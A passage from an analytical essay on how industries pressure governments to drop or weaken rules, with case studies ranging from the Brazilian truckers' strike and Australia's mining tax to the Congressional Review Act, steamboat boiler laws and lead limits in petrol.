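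That bill came to up to R$9.5 billion in subsidies and R$4 billion in tax cuts, according to the Brazilian government's *Estimativas de Cálculo do Custo das Desonerações e do Programa de Subvenção*. An independent fiscal watchdog had estimated R$14.7 billion. The finance ministry replied that its best estimate was lower, at R$12.8 billion, because the tax cuts would affect six months of revenue in 2018 rather than seven, and a tenth of the fuel sold as diesel was biodiesel, which did not qualify. To help pay for the deal, the government cut R$1.2 billion from health, education, sanitation and housing.

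The finance ministry also estimated that ten days of strike had cost the economy R$15 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, according to Cleber Toledo's *Greve dos caminhoneiros custará R$ 15 bilhões para economia*. At R$1.5 billion a day, nine more days of blockades would have cost as much as the R$13.5 billion concession. This comparison makes holding out look better than it should, because most of the concession moved money from taxpayers to diesel users, while the spoiled milk and the output of idle factories were lost. But the Ministério do Planejamento's *Análise da atividade no primeiro trimestre de 2018* (2018) found that economic activity recovered quickly, so the damage from a longer strike might not have lasted either. The finance minister defended the deal by saying that the government had to offer something to get the economy working again, according to Congresso em Foco's *Governo pode aumentar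 imposto para compensar diesel mais barato*.

Drivers did not get the full cut in diesel prices they had been promised. A Gazeta do Acre's *Preço do diesel não teve queda prometida por governo federal* (2018) reported that the average pump price in June was only R$0.15 lower than before the strike. The minimum freight rates lasted longer, because Congress wrote them into law that August. The rates fit Stigler's account of regulation, since an industry used a moment of political strength to get its prices fixed. The truckers could still frighten the government. In April 2019, amid talk of another strike, President Jair Bolsonaro intervened to stop Petrobras from raising the price of diesel by 5.7%.

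### The European farmers' protests

The European case involves a protective rule, but it is a weaker example of a concession than the headlines suggested. In June 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation to halve pesticide use by 2030. The European Parliament voted it down in November 2023. BNN Bloomberg's *EU Drops Plan to Halve Pesticide Use After Farmer Protests* reports that worries about harvests and the lack of substitutes outweighed concern for the environment. The member states were also making no progress on the proposal.

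Farmers then protested in several countries, and on 31 January and 1 February 2024 they gathered outside the Parliament in Brussels. On 6 February, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would withdraw the proposal. According to Agriland, she said the subject would stay on the agenda and a more mature proposal could follow. Eunews (2024) linked her decision to the European elections due that June.

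The protests probably affected the timing of the withdrawal more than the fate of the proposal, which had little chance of becoming law. Table.Media's *Green Deal failure in agriculture not just down to farmer protests* (2024) made the same point the next day. Politicians who supported the farmers gave a simpler explanation. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, credited the tractor protests, according to ANSA's *Tractor protests forced EU to reverse its 'madness'* (2024). If farmers believe him, the withdrawal encourages another blockade just as much as if the protests had defeated the proposal.

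The EU's changes to rules already in force are better evidence. That spring it dropped a requirement that farmers receiving subsidies leave part of their land fallow. It also exempted farms of up to ten hectares, well over half of all recipients, from inspections and penalties under the environmental conditions attached to the subsidies, though the conditions themselves still applied.

The French protest was against a tax and the Brazilian one against a price, which limits what they can show about safety rules. Both governments made up the money elsewhere, but another tax cannot replace the protection lost when a government drops a safety rule. The value of that protection is also harder to estimate, so ministers under pressure can persuade themselves that the rule was not worth much. But they also know that voters will blame them if people die after they drop it.

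Canada's experience in early 2022 suggests that blockades do not always defeat health rules. Truckers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings, initially to protest against a vaccination requirement for drivers entering the country. The federal government invoked emergency powers, cleared the streets and kept the requirement for several more months. Most truckers were already vaccinated, the main trucking association condemned the blockades, and the government had won an election only the previous September.

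### Structural power and capital strikes

Companies can put similar pressure on a government without blocking anything. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom explained that governments in a market economy leave most decisions about jobs, production and investment to businesses. They can forbid a company to do something, but they generally cannot order it to build a factory, so they have to give it reasons to build one. Because politicians who preside over a recession tend to lose office, they try to keep businesses willing to invest, often before any business has asked. This is structural power, the influence a firm has because the economy or the state depends on its investment, products or services.

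Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, applied the idea of a "capital strike" to the Obama administration. In a capital strike, businesses hold back investment and demand policy changes. Once a government has given way to one, a threat may be enough, or even a remark about low business confidence. Young and colleagues argue that scholars pay too much attention to campaign donations and lobbying, and too little to companies' control over jobs, credit and tax revenue. They use capital strikes and the threat of them to explain why limits on bank size and tougher capital requirements were either left out of the 2010 financial reforms or later lost much of their force, at a time when the public was furious with the banks.

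The argument that companies withhold investment to win policy changes is hard to test in a recession, because companies also stop investing when they have too few customers. Young and colleagues accept that market forces caused most of the disinvestment in 2008, but argue that businesses then used it to bargain. The best evidence of a capital strike is therefore a company's statement of which policy it wants changed before it will invest again.

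Structural power also depends on whether a company can go elsewhere. Farrell and Newman, in *Structuring Power*, argue that companies' exit options can change, and that businesses and their opponents fight over them. For instance, governments can make leaving harder by agreeing common rules with their neighbours, and companies can make it easier by finding a friendlier authority.

### Australia's mining tax

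Mining companies can threaten to dig their next mine in another country, even though they cannot move an ore deposit. On 2 May 2010 the Australian government announced a 40% tax on mining profits above a set level. Companies formed a common front within days, according to *The power of hope* (2016), although the government had expected small mining companies to work out where their own interests lay. In early June the mining company Xstrata suspended spending on two projects in Queensland and blamed the tax. The suspension fits the definition of a capital strike.

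The industry also advertised heavily. The Minerals Council of Australia spent A$17.2 million, BHP Billiton A$4.2 million, and Rio Tinto and a smaller association together about A$0.8 million, according to London Mining Network's *HOW much does it cost to bring down a prime minister?* (2011). The government ran its own advertisements, on a budget the opposition leader put at A$38 million. The Irish Times' *Mining magnates triumph over commies, gooses and Kevin Rudd* describes one government advertisement in which an actor gave a lecture with slides.

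On 24 June, 53 days after announcing the tax, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd lost his job to his deputy, Julia Gillard. On 2 July she announced a narrower tax that she had agreed with the three largest companies. According to Swoboda, writing for Australia's parliamentary library, the government expected in May 2010 that the original tax would raise A$12 billion in its first two years. By November 2011 it expected A$7.7 billion from the replacement over the same period. The concession was probably larger than this gap, because the later forecast used different commodity prices. In its first six months the new tax raised only A$126 million, and the next government repealed it in 2014.

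Scholars disagree about why the government lost. *The Structural Power of Business and the Power of Ideas* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2014) argues that business power depends on what people believe about it. That fits this dispute, since the industry's warnings about lost investment mattered long before anybody could check them. The Independent's *The real political power Down Under* found no evidence for the warnings, but reported that around half of the public sided with the miners. *The Political Power of Big Business* (Marsh, 2014) objects that Bell and Hindmoor deal with only part of Lindblom's theory and so explain only part of the case.

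Rudd's government also made mistakes unrelated to structural power. It announced the tax without preparing the public for it and did not plan to legislate until after an election, which gave the companies months to campaign against it. Fear of more advertisements during the election campaign then hurried Gillard into a settlement, according to Michael West Media's *Resource tax deal shows power of advertising and public relations*.

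### Uber and Lyft leave Austin

Uber and Lyft carried out their threat to leave Austin, Texas, but at first it won them no concession. In December 2015 the city council decided to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. The two companies spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the rule with weaker checks. On 7 May 2016 voters rejected their proposal by 56% to 44%, and two days later both companies stopped operating in the city.

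Austin did not give in. Within weeks, several smaller companies and a new non-profit service, RideAustin, took over much of the business, and their drivers submitted fingerprints. The change inconvenienced passengers, as well as drivers who had relied on Uber, but the city could tolerate the disruption.

The companies won in the state legislature instead. In May 2017 Texas passed a law that put the state in charge of ride-hailing and cancelled local rules like Austin's. It required background checks based on drivers' names, not fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin on the day the governor signed it. This was preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. It shows how a company can avoid having to either comply or leave by moving the decision to a different government. Leaving Austin gave the companies a vivid example to show legislators, but they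 may not have needed it, since most other states had passed similar laws by then, usually without any company leaving a city first.

### Facebook, Meta and the news

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a law to make large platforms pay news publishers. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. On 18 February, a day after the lower house approved the bill, Facebook stopped Australians from reading or sharing news on its service. It also blocked the pages of health departments, charities and emergency services during the COVID-19 pandemic.

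On 23 February the government announced amendments, and Facebook agreed to restore the news. The law passed two days later. The amendments required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers, and to give a month's notice, before applying the law to it. The law led Facebook and Google to sign deals with many publishers, but the government did not apply it to either company. This left publishers exposed when Facebook's owner, now called Meta, said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

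Canada passed its own version, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Google threatened to remove news, then accepted an exemption in return for paying C$100 million a year to Canadian news organisations. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since that summer. This is a lawful way to avoid the Act, which applies only to platforms that carry news. Meta loses little from the block and could continue it indefinitely, but the government could bear it too. The block mostly hurt publishers who lost readers and Canadians who had used Facebook to follow the news.

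The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but its future was in doubt. The news site Politico, citing an unnamed official, reported in November that the government had been close to exempting Meta before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the proposal, Meta would restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). The minister responsible refused to discuss the matter. The head of the publishers' association said in August that he had seen "zero evidence" of a retreat (Legree, *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift*, 2026), and in November he still thought the deal was only a rumour.

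A deal is more plausible because Meta's head of public policy in Canada said in early November that the dispute would "very likely" be resolved in trade talks. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads this as a pressure tactic and points out that Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025. The blogger howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, argues that the reported terms would give Meta back its Canadian news audience for nothing and let it choose which publishers to pay for material to use in its AI products. A parliamentary committee has recommended upholding the Act in trade negotiations. On 2 December Unifor, the union that represents many Canadian journalists, urged the government to reject any deal worth less than Google's (*Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026).

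Canada has held out against Meta for more than three years without getting any money from it under the Act. Enforcement has also been slow. Some news still reaches Meta's platforms, and by late November the Canadian regulator had gone 290 days without deciding a legal challenge about this, according to howardalaw. Meanwhile, the government is spending more of its own money. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts roughly C$1.5 billion for culture and news in the 2026 budget and concludes that Canada has largely abandoned its policy of making platforms pay.

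### When governments yield and when they hold

Seven disputes are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and most of these became famous because a government gave way, but they do show which explanations fit badly.

| Dispute | Next election | Was the rule operating? | Time until a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| French lorry tax | Local, in 5 months | No | 3 days after the clash at the gantry |
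| Brazilian diesel prices | National, in 4 months | Yes | 1 day for the first offer, 6 for the main one |
| EU pesticide proposal | European, in 4 months | No | 5 days after the Brussels protests |
| Australian mining tax | National, within months | No | 2 months |
| Austin fingerprint checks | City, in 6 months | Only just | None by the city; the state overrode it after a year |
| Australian news law | National, in 15 months | No | 5 days |
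| Canadian news law | National, in about 2 years | No | None by December 2026 |

The availability of substitutes best explains when governments concede. Brazil had no other way to move its food and fuel, and the government made its first offer within a day. Austin had new ride-hailing services within weeks and did not concede. A company has less leverage over a government when its customers can easily switch, whether it sells rides or AI models. Australia's quick deal with Facebook fits less well, because Australians could still read the news on publishers' own sites. But the Australian government gave up less than governments did in the other quick concessions, and publishers still got paid.

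Public sympathy helped the miners and the Brazilian truckers. A Datafolha poll near the end of the truckers' strike found that 87% of Brazilians supported it, even as petrol stations ran out of fuel. Uber and Lyft failed to win a majority of the vote in Austin despite spending heavily. Facebook lost sympathy in Australia by blocking health information, which may be one reason the government passed the law at all.

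An industry is stronger when its members act together, as the Australian miners did. In Canada, Google weakened the platforms' position by making a separate deal, which produced money for publishers and left Meta alone in refusing to pay. But a divided industry can also be harder for a government to settle with. The Brazilian truckers had no leader who could call off the strike, so the government had to improve its offer until thousands of individual drivers went home.

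All three governments that faced physical disruption had an election within five months, but this is limited evidence that elections influenced their concessions. Many governments are that close to an election at any given time, and Temer was not standing for re-election. The link is clearer in Australia, where the new prime minister settled with the miners shortly before calling an election.

A rule is easier to give up before it takes effect, because nobody has yet benefited from it and companies have not yet paid to comply. Most of the quick concessions involved rules at this stage. The French state had already built its gantries and hired customs staff, but no road had yet received any money from the tax. Brazil is the main exception, since market pricing had been operating there for about two years. In Canada, the law survived even though Meta began its block before the duty to pay had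 taken effect.

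## Postponement, dilution and repeal

A government that has decided to back down, whether after a blockade or a private request from an industry, still has to deal with the written rule. Repeal is the most open way to undo it, but opponents seldom try that first. The table lists six formal ways, roughly from least to most visible.

| Way | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | The text stays the same but applies later | Colorado delayed its 2024 AI law before it took effect |
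| Reinterpretation | Officials read the same text as requiring less | The EPA let factories leave its strictest standards for toxic air pollution in 2018 |
| Dilution | An amendment narrows the scope, duties or penalties | Congress cut the penalty for lacking health insurance to $0 in 2017 |
| Replacement | A different rule on the same subject takes over | Congress swapped a welfare entitlement for fixed grants to states in 1996 |
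| Preemption | A higher government's law displaces it | Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint checks in 2017 |
| Repeal | The body that made the rule, or a higher one, removes it | The United States ended alcohol prohibition in 1933 |

The order is only rough, since the suspension of the French lorry tax was front-page news. The categories can also overlap. In *Undoing Past Policies*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa treats the health insurance change as an amendment, because the duty to have insurance stayed in law. Patashnik (2020) calls it a repeal in *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration*. The practical difference is small, because people who ignore the duty face no penalty.

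American courts take it seriously when an agency postpones a rule on its own. In 2017 the EPA paused parts of a rule on methane leaks from oil and gas wells for 90 days. A federal appeals court struck down the pause, reasoning that delaying a rule amounts to amending or revoking it. A legislature, however, can postpone its own law without giving reasons.

An agency can weaken a rule by reinterpreting it, which can take no more than a memo. Since 1995 the EPA had held that a factory subject to its strictest standards for toxic air pollution must keep meeting them even if its emissions later fell below the threshold. In January 2018 the agency withdrew that reading, so factories that fell below the threshold could stop following those standards. Supporters said this rewarded factories for cutting pollution, while critics pointed out that a factory could then let its emissions rise again to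 just under the threshold.

Preemption differs from the other five because the government that made the rule may still want it. In the United States, Congress can state that a federal law displaces state law. Courts can also infer preemption where a firm could not obey both laws, or where federal rules leave no room for state ones. Some federal laws set a minimum and leave stricter state rules in place. Others set a maximum or forbid states to regulate the matter. Firms argue, often correctly, that one national rule costs less to follow than fifty different ones, which is a reason to set a single standard but not to make it weak.

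### Why opponents try the quieter ways first

A rule can also weaken without anybody changing it. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this drift, and his paper *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) made it central to the study of American social policy. Congress had abolished few social programmes since the 1970s, but employers had cut back on pensions and health insurance, and the programmes had not expanded to cover the new risks.

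Workplace safety fines show how drift weakens enforcement. From 1990 until 2016, the most an American employer could pay for a serious safety violation was $7,000. By the time Congress let the fines catch up with inflation, that maximum had lost about 44% of its value, and it rose by 78%, to $12,471. The size of the penalty, one of the terms in Becker's formula, had shrunk in real terms for a quarter of a century without a vote to reduce it.

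Hacker argues that opponents' choice of method depends on how hard it is to change the law and how hard it is to use an existing policy in a new way. Where both are hard, opponents do best to block any update and let the policy drift. If officials have room to apply the policy differently, opponents can work through them instead. Open abolition makes sense only when both are easy. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, adds that abolishing a programme is especially difficult in the United States because so many people and institutions can veto it. The pattern extends beyond the United States. *Three Routes to Pension Reform* (2010) describes how many industrial countries changed their pension systems gradually rather than discarding them.

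Quiet methods such as delay also spare politicians some of the blame, and they can be a better investment for an industry than seeking repeal. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $50 million a year for ten years. A repeal campaign with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of $50 million. A campaign for a two-year delay with a 60% chance of success has an expected value of $60 million, and the industry can still seek repeal later.

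### How often Congress repeals laws

Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead compiled the first list of major American repeals from old newspapers, reference books and writing of the period. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015), they counted 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 for each two-year Congress. They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate what makes a law likely to be repealed sooner.

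Party strength mattered most in whether Congress repealed a law. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, with a backlog of laws it wanted to reverse. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995 after decades mostly in the minority, a standard increase in party unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). For a party that had controlled both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

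In later work covering every bill introduced over 60 years, the two found repeals less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Ragusa gives several reasons. A new law can include something for everyone whose vote it needs, but a repeal can only restore the old policy. By the time a repeal is proposed, some people rely on the law, and the party that passed it will defend it. The risk of repeal is highest in the first ten years after a law passes and then drops sharply.

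Ragusa used these findings to predict that the Republican Congress elected in 2024 would struggle to repeal the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy. In July 2025 Congress ended the Act's tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, but left other parts in place. The prediction was right about repeal, but the amendments still reduced support for new wind farms. Counts of repealed statutes leave out such amendments, as well as postponements and changes to agency rules, so they understate how often laws are weakened.

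In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik found that broad reforms last when they reshape the interests around them. Airline deregulation survived partly because Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and airlines rebuilt their businesses around open competition. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left Congress free to create new ones, and it soon did. By the same reasoning, firms that have already paid to comply with a safety rule may defend it, because they do not want rivals to undercut them by avoiding it.

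Eric Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) deals with policies that create enemies. According to New Books Network's *Eric M. Patashnik, "Countermobilization"*, backlash follows when a policy imposes losses, goes too far or threatens arrangements people are strongly attached to. Patashnik traced backlashes through New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 and found that they spread from civil rights into many other policy areas. Newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure, since journalists may simply have come to use the word "backlash" more freely.

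### Prohibition and the failure to enforce it

Opponents of the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, predicted from the start how it would fail. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, found about three dozen members of Congress who warned in debate that nobody could enforce it, particularly in the cities. One of the amendment's managers in the House replied that he was not afraid to trust the states.

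Prohibition depended on the states and the federal government enforcing it together. Nearly every state passed its own enforcement law, but many then left the work to federal agents, who were often inefficient or corrupt. New York passed a law in 1921, did not fund it and repealed it two years later. In 1926 state legislatures spent eight times as much on enforcing fish and game laws as on enforcing prohibition. Juries in many cities refused to convict.

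Prohibition was poorly enforced, but it still reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption fell at first to about 30% of its level before Prohibition, then recovered to 60% or 70% within several years. Support for the ban faded through the 1920s and collapsed in the Depression, when a legal drinks industry could provide jobs and tax revenue. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it in about nine months, faster than they had ratified the ban.

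Mayhew and Yan admit that the Depression's role in the repeal of Prohibition is unclear. Failed enforcement probably made repeal possible, and the economic crisis determined when it came. State governments had been undoing Prohibition piece by piece for a decade before Congress acted.

### The seat-belt interlock

The interlock failed for nearly the opposite reason: drivers could not avoid it. Federal regulators had wanted cars to protect people automatically, for example with airbags. Manufacturers resisted, and the government let them install interlocks instead in 1974 models. The interlock stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

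Early surveys found that drivers of cars with the seat-belt interlock wore belts about twice as often as drivers of the previous year's models. But the interlock infuriated drivers, because a bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. They complained to Congress, and in October 1974, about a year after the cars went on sale, a new law barred regulators from requiring the interlock or a continuous warning buzzer.

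This fits Patashnik's theory well, because the rule interfered with a daily habit of millions of people at once. Capture is a poor explanation, since the angriest opponents were the people the rule protected. Manufacturers still benefited, because the same law gave Congress a veto over any future airbag requirement, and the industry disliked airbags much more than belts.

### The ergonomics rule and the Congressional Review Act

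In November 2000, two months before President Clinton left office, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule to prevent back injuries, repetitive strain and similar harm at work. Employers would have had to redesign jobs that caused such injuries. OSHA had been preparing the rule for most of a decade, and Congress had used spending bills in the 1990s to delay it. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $4.5 billion a year and bring benefits of $9.1 billion. Some business groups put the cost above $100 billion.

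In March 2001 the new Congress overturned OSHA's ergonomics rule, in the first successful use of the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can reject them by a joint resolution. Senators cannot block the vote by prolonging debate, so the resolution needs only a simple majority rather than the usual 60 votes. If the president signs it, the agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress authorises it. The Act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it (Hart-Curran 2026, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*). The Senate rejected the ergonomics rule by 56 votes to 44 and the House by 223 to 206, and OSHA has not issued another one since.

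Harvard Law Review's *From Destruction to Construction* calls the Congressional Review Act a one-way ratchet, because restoring a rejected rule would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Congress has 60 session days to use the Act's fast track for rejecting a rule, and the clock restarts when a new Congress arrives. An incoming government can therefore remove rules issued in its predecessor's last months.

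Republicans used the Congressional Review Act to overturn 14 of the Obama administration's late rules in 2017, and two actions by the consumer finance regulator during Trump's first term. Democrats used it three times in 2021. Another 22 resolutions in 2025 brought the total to 42, of which Trump had signed 38, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) describes how nine of the 22 resolutions stretched the Act beyond its usual limits. Three cancelled waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones. Federal law preempts those standards without a waiver, so Congress used the Act to bring about preemption. Both the Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the waivers were not rules, so the Act did not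 apply to them. The other six resolutions rejected plans for managing public land, one of them from 2022. Agencies had never submitted these plans to Congress, so Congress's deadline for rejecting them had never started to run.

Timing protected many other rules. The Biden administration finished its most important ones before the exposed period began in August 2024. Of the more than 100 major rules it chose to issue after that date, Congress rejected only two. Congress also rejected five rules that came out late because campaigners had sued to force agencies to issue them, and those campaigners may now have lost the chance of a similar rule for good. The essay's co-author Richard Revesz ran the White House office that managed this timetable, so he has an interest in calling it a success, but the small number of rejections supports his claim. An agency can still repeal a rule that escapes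 the fast track, but an ordinary repeal takes longer and has to survive in court.

It is still unclear how much the ban on similar rules will matter. One appeals court has read it narrowly, according to The Regulatory Review, and Guillén's *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition* (August 2026) reported that a full appeals court would reconsider a panel's ruling on the question. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Implications of the Midterms for the Congressional Review Act* suggests that the Act may also play a different role once Democrats take over Congress. To reject the Trump administration's rules, they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

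### Looser bank rules and Silicon Valley Bank

The 2010 bank rules survived the 2017 change of government, but in a weaker form. The Dodd-Frank Act had required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion, with the support of some Democrats. The Federal Reserve could still keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened many of those too. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, arguing that banks like his did not endanger the financial system.

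The bank's assets then tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion. They were trying to take out another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank the next day. The government promised to protect all deposits because it feared the panic would spread.

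That April the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, and then supervisors who were slow to recognise the problems and to force a solution. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. He also concluded that the looser rules, and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive, had hindered supervision. Staff described pressure to gather more proof before they acted.

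The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, but the 2019 changes left Silicon Valley Bank exempt. The review estimated that under the full requirement, the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Fed when it loosened the rules, denied that the changes contributed to the failure. Good arguments support him. The bank could have met the requirement by buying more government bonds, which were also losing value, and no such requirement assumes that a quarter of deposits will leave in a day. The Fed's stress tests at the time did not include a sharp rise in interest rates. Barr was also judging his predecessor's policy.

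The old rules would probably have exposed the bank's weakness earlier, though it is much less certain that they would have saved it. A shortfall in December would have given supervisors a clear violation to act on three months before the run. But they already had 31 warnings open and had not made the bank fix the problems. Diluted rules and timid enforcement both contributed to the failure, and the evidence does not show precisely how much each contributed.

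### Telling correction from defeat

Supporters of repeal argue that undoing a rule may be how a democracy corrects a mistake. Three senators made this case for the Congressional Review Act in a 1996 statement, cited by Cramer (2026). They said that rules can turn out very differently from what Congress or the public expected, and that elected officials should be able to stop them. Harvard Law Review accepts that the Act is legitimate and democratic, and proposes a matching fast track for approving rules. The argument for repeal is strongest for rules of the kind Stigler described, such as those that airline deregulation removed.

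Ragusa doubts that lawmakers usually repeal laws to fix problems. He and Birkhead found little evidence of this in their data, and he regards politicians' claims that they do so as empty talk. This finding is about repeals in general, however, and a partisan majority can still remove a bad law.

A single case is easier to judge if the rule operated long enough to produce evidence. Prohibition lasted more than 13 years, so its supporters could hardly argue by the end that it needed more time. Congress rejected the ergonomics rule before employers had to meet most of its requirements, so legislators had only competing forecasts to go on. Those forecasts were never tested, and OSHA's could have been far too optimistic.

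It also helps to know whether the people a rule protected wanted it gone, and whether the government found another way to protect them. The interlock's repeal looks mostly like a correction, because drivers asked Congress for it and states began requiring them to wear belts from 1984, which most Americans now do. The rejection of the ergonomics rule looks more like a defeat, because employers led the campaign against it while unions defended it, and OSHA replaced it with only voluntary guidelines and occasional cases under its general powers.

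The effects of relaxing a rule are useful evidence, but they may not settle whether relaxing it was a mistake. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, and Lee Friedman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that higher limits had led to about 12,500 additional deaths over ten years. Drivers also saved a great deal of time, so people who agree on both effects can still disagree about the repeal.

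In 1981 the Reagan administration revoked a requirement for automatic protection in cars, on the grounds that manufacturers planned to meet it with automatic belts that people could easily detach. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the decision two years later. The justices reasoned that if the belts were the problem, regulators should have explained why they did not simply require airbags. The government brought the requirement back in 1984.

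## Cases where enforcement held, and what they had in common

The 1983 ruling on automatic belts went against an industry that had fought the requirement for over a decade. Enforcement became stricter in four other cases despite resistance from at least part of the industry: American steamboats in 1852, oil refining in the 1980s, the cigarette business in the 1990s and factories in western India from 2009.

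### Steamboat boilers

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state and achieved almost nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July and replaced the law's weak inspection system in 1852. The comparison below draws on *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) and a 2026 law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*.

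| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Local judges appointed them and boat owners paid them $5 per inspection | A federal inspection service, paid by the government |
| Boilers | Two inspections a year, with no criteria for passing | A yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch |
| Crew | No licences | Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots |
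| Equipment | "Suitable" lifeboats | Set numbers of lifeboats and life preservers, and a safety valve in a locked case |
| Liability | An explosion counted as evidence of negligence | Congress dropped this provision |

The $5 fee was the inspectors' only income from the work, so they had little reason to turn a boat away. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure.

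Multiplying the death rates in Langlois and colleagues' paper by its estimates of distance travelled gives the following numbers of deaths from boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.

| Period | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 735 | 3.0 | 246 |
| 1839–1852 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 92 |
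| 1853–1860 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

Travel was already getting safer before Congress acted, and 1838 was an unusually deadly year, so the fall in risk after each Act doesn't by itself show that the Act worked. Langlois and colleagues allowed for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, and found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act. After the 1852 Act, explosions per person-mile were about 65% lower than their model predicted without it, and deaths about 83% lower.

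They still dispute the older account by John Burke, a historian of technology, in which federal regulation rescued passengers from a failing system. Pumps that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked had spread shortly before 1852, and may explain some of the improvement. They also project that if earlier trends had continued, explosions would have been more than four times as frequent as they actually were in 1853, but less than twice as frequent by 1860. Part of the Act's effect may therefore have been to bring forward improvements that were coming anyway.

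Even the number of deaths is uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths in seven explosions during the eight months before the Act, but the figures for the western rivers imply 238 in all of 1852. Explosions elsewhere may account for some of the difference.

Steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the Act, while western owners wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections. Owners also supported licensing, perhaps because it stopped rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified engineers. In return they got rid of the provision on negligence, although few victims had ever sued under it.

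The new system still relied on local officials, and in April 1865 it failed badly. The steamboat *Sultana* left Memphis with a poorly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it was built to carry. The boiler exploded, and probably more than 1,700 people died. In 1871 Congress gave the inspection service central authority and let inspectors limit passenger numbers.

### Lead in petrol

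Refiners added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock cheaply. The EPA began limiting lead in 1973, and a closely divided appeals court upheld the limits in 1976. By 1981 large refiners could use an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all their petrol, while the smallest could use more than five times as much.

The Reagan administration put these limits on its list of rules to relax. In December 1981 the EPA's head, Anne Gorsuch, met representatives of Thriftway, a small refiner in New Mexico, and reportedly assured them that she would not enforce the limits against the company. In February 1982 the agency formally began considering whether to loosen or abolish the limits.

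In October 1982 the EPA instead tightened the limits on lead in petrol. A national health survey had found that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. Doctors and members of Congress used this evidence against the proposal to relax the limits, and the Thriftway meeting had become an embarrassment. The refiners were also divided, because large companies had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol and resented the looser limits for small competitors.

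The new rule allowed 1.1 grams of lead in each gallon of leaded petrol and phased out most of the special treatment for small refiners. The previous limit, an average across all petrol, had a loophole that let refiners put more lead in each leaded gallon as the unleaded share of their output grew. A refiner whose output was half unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5, and at three-quarters unleaded it could put in 2 grams.

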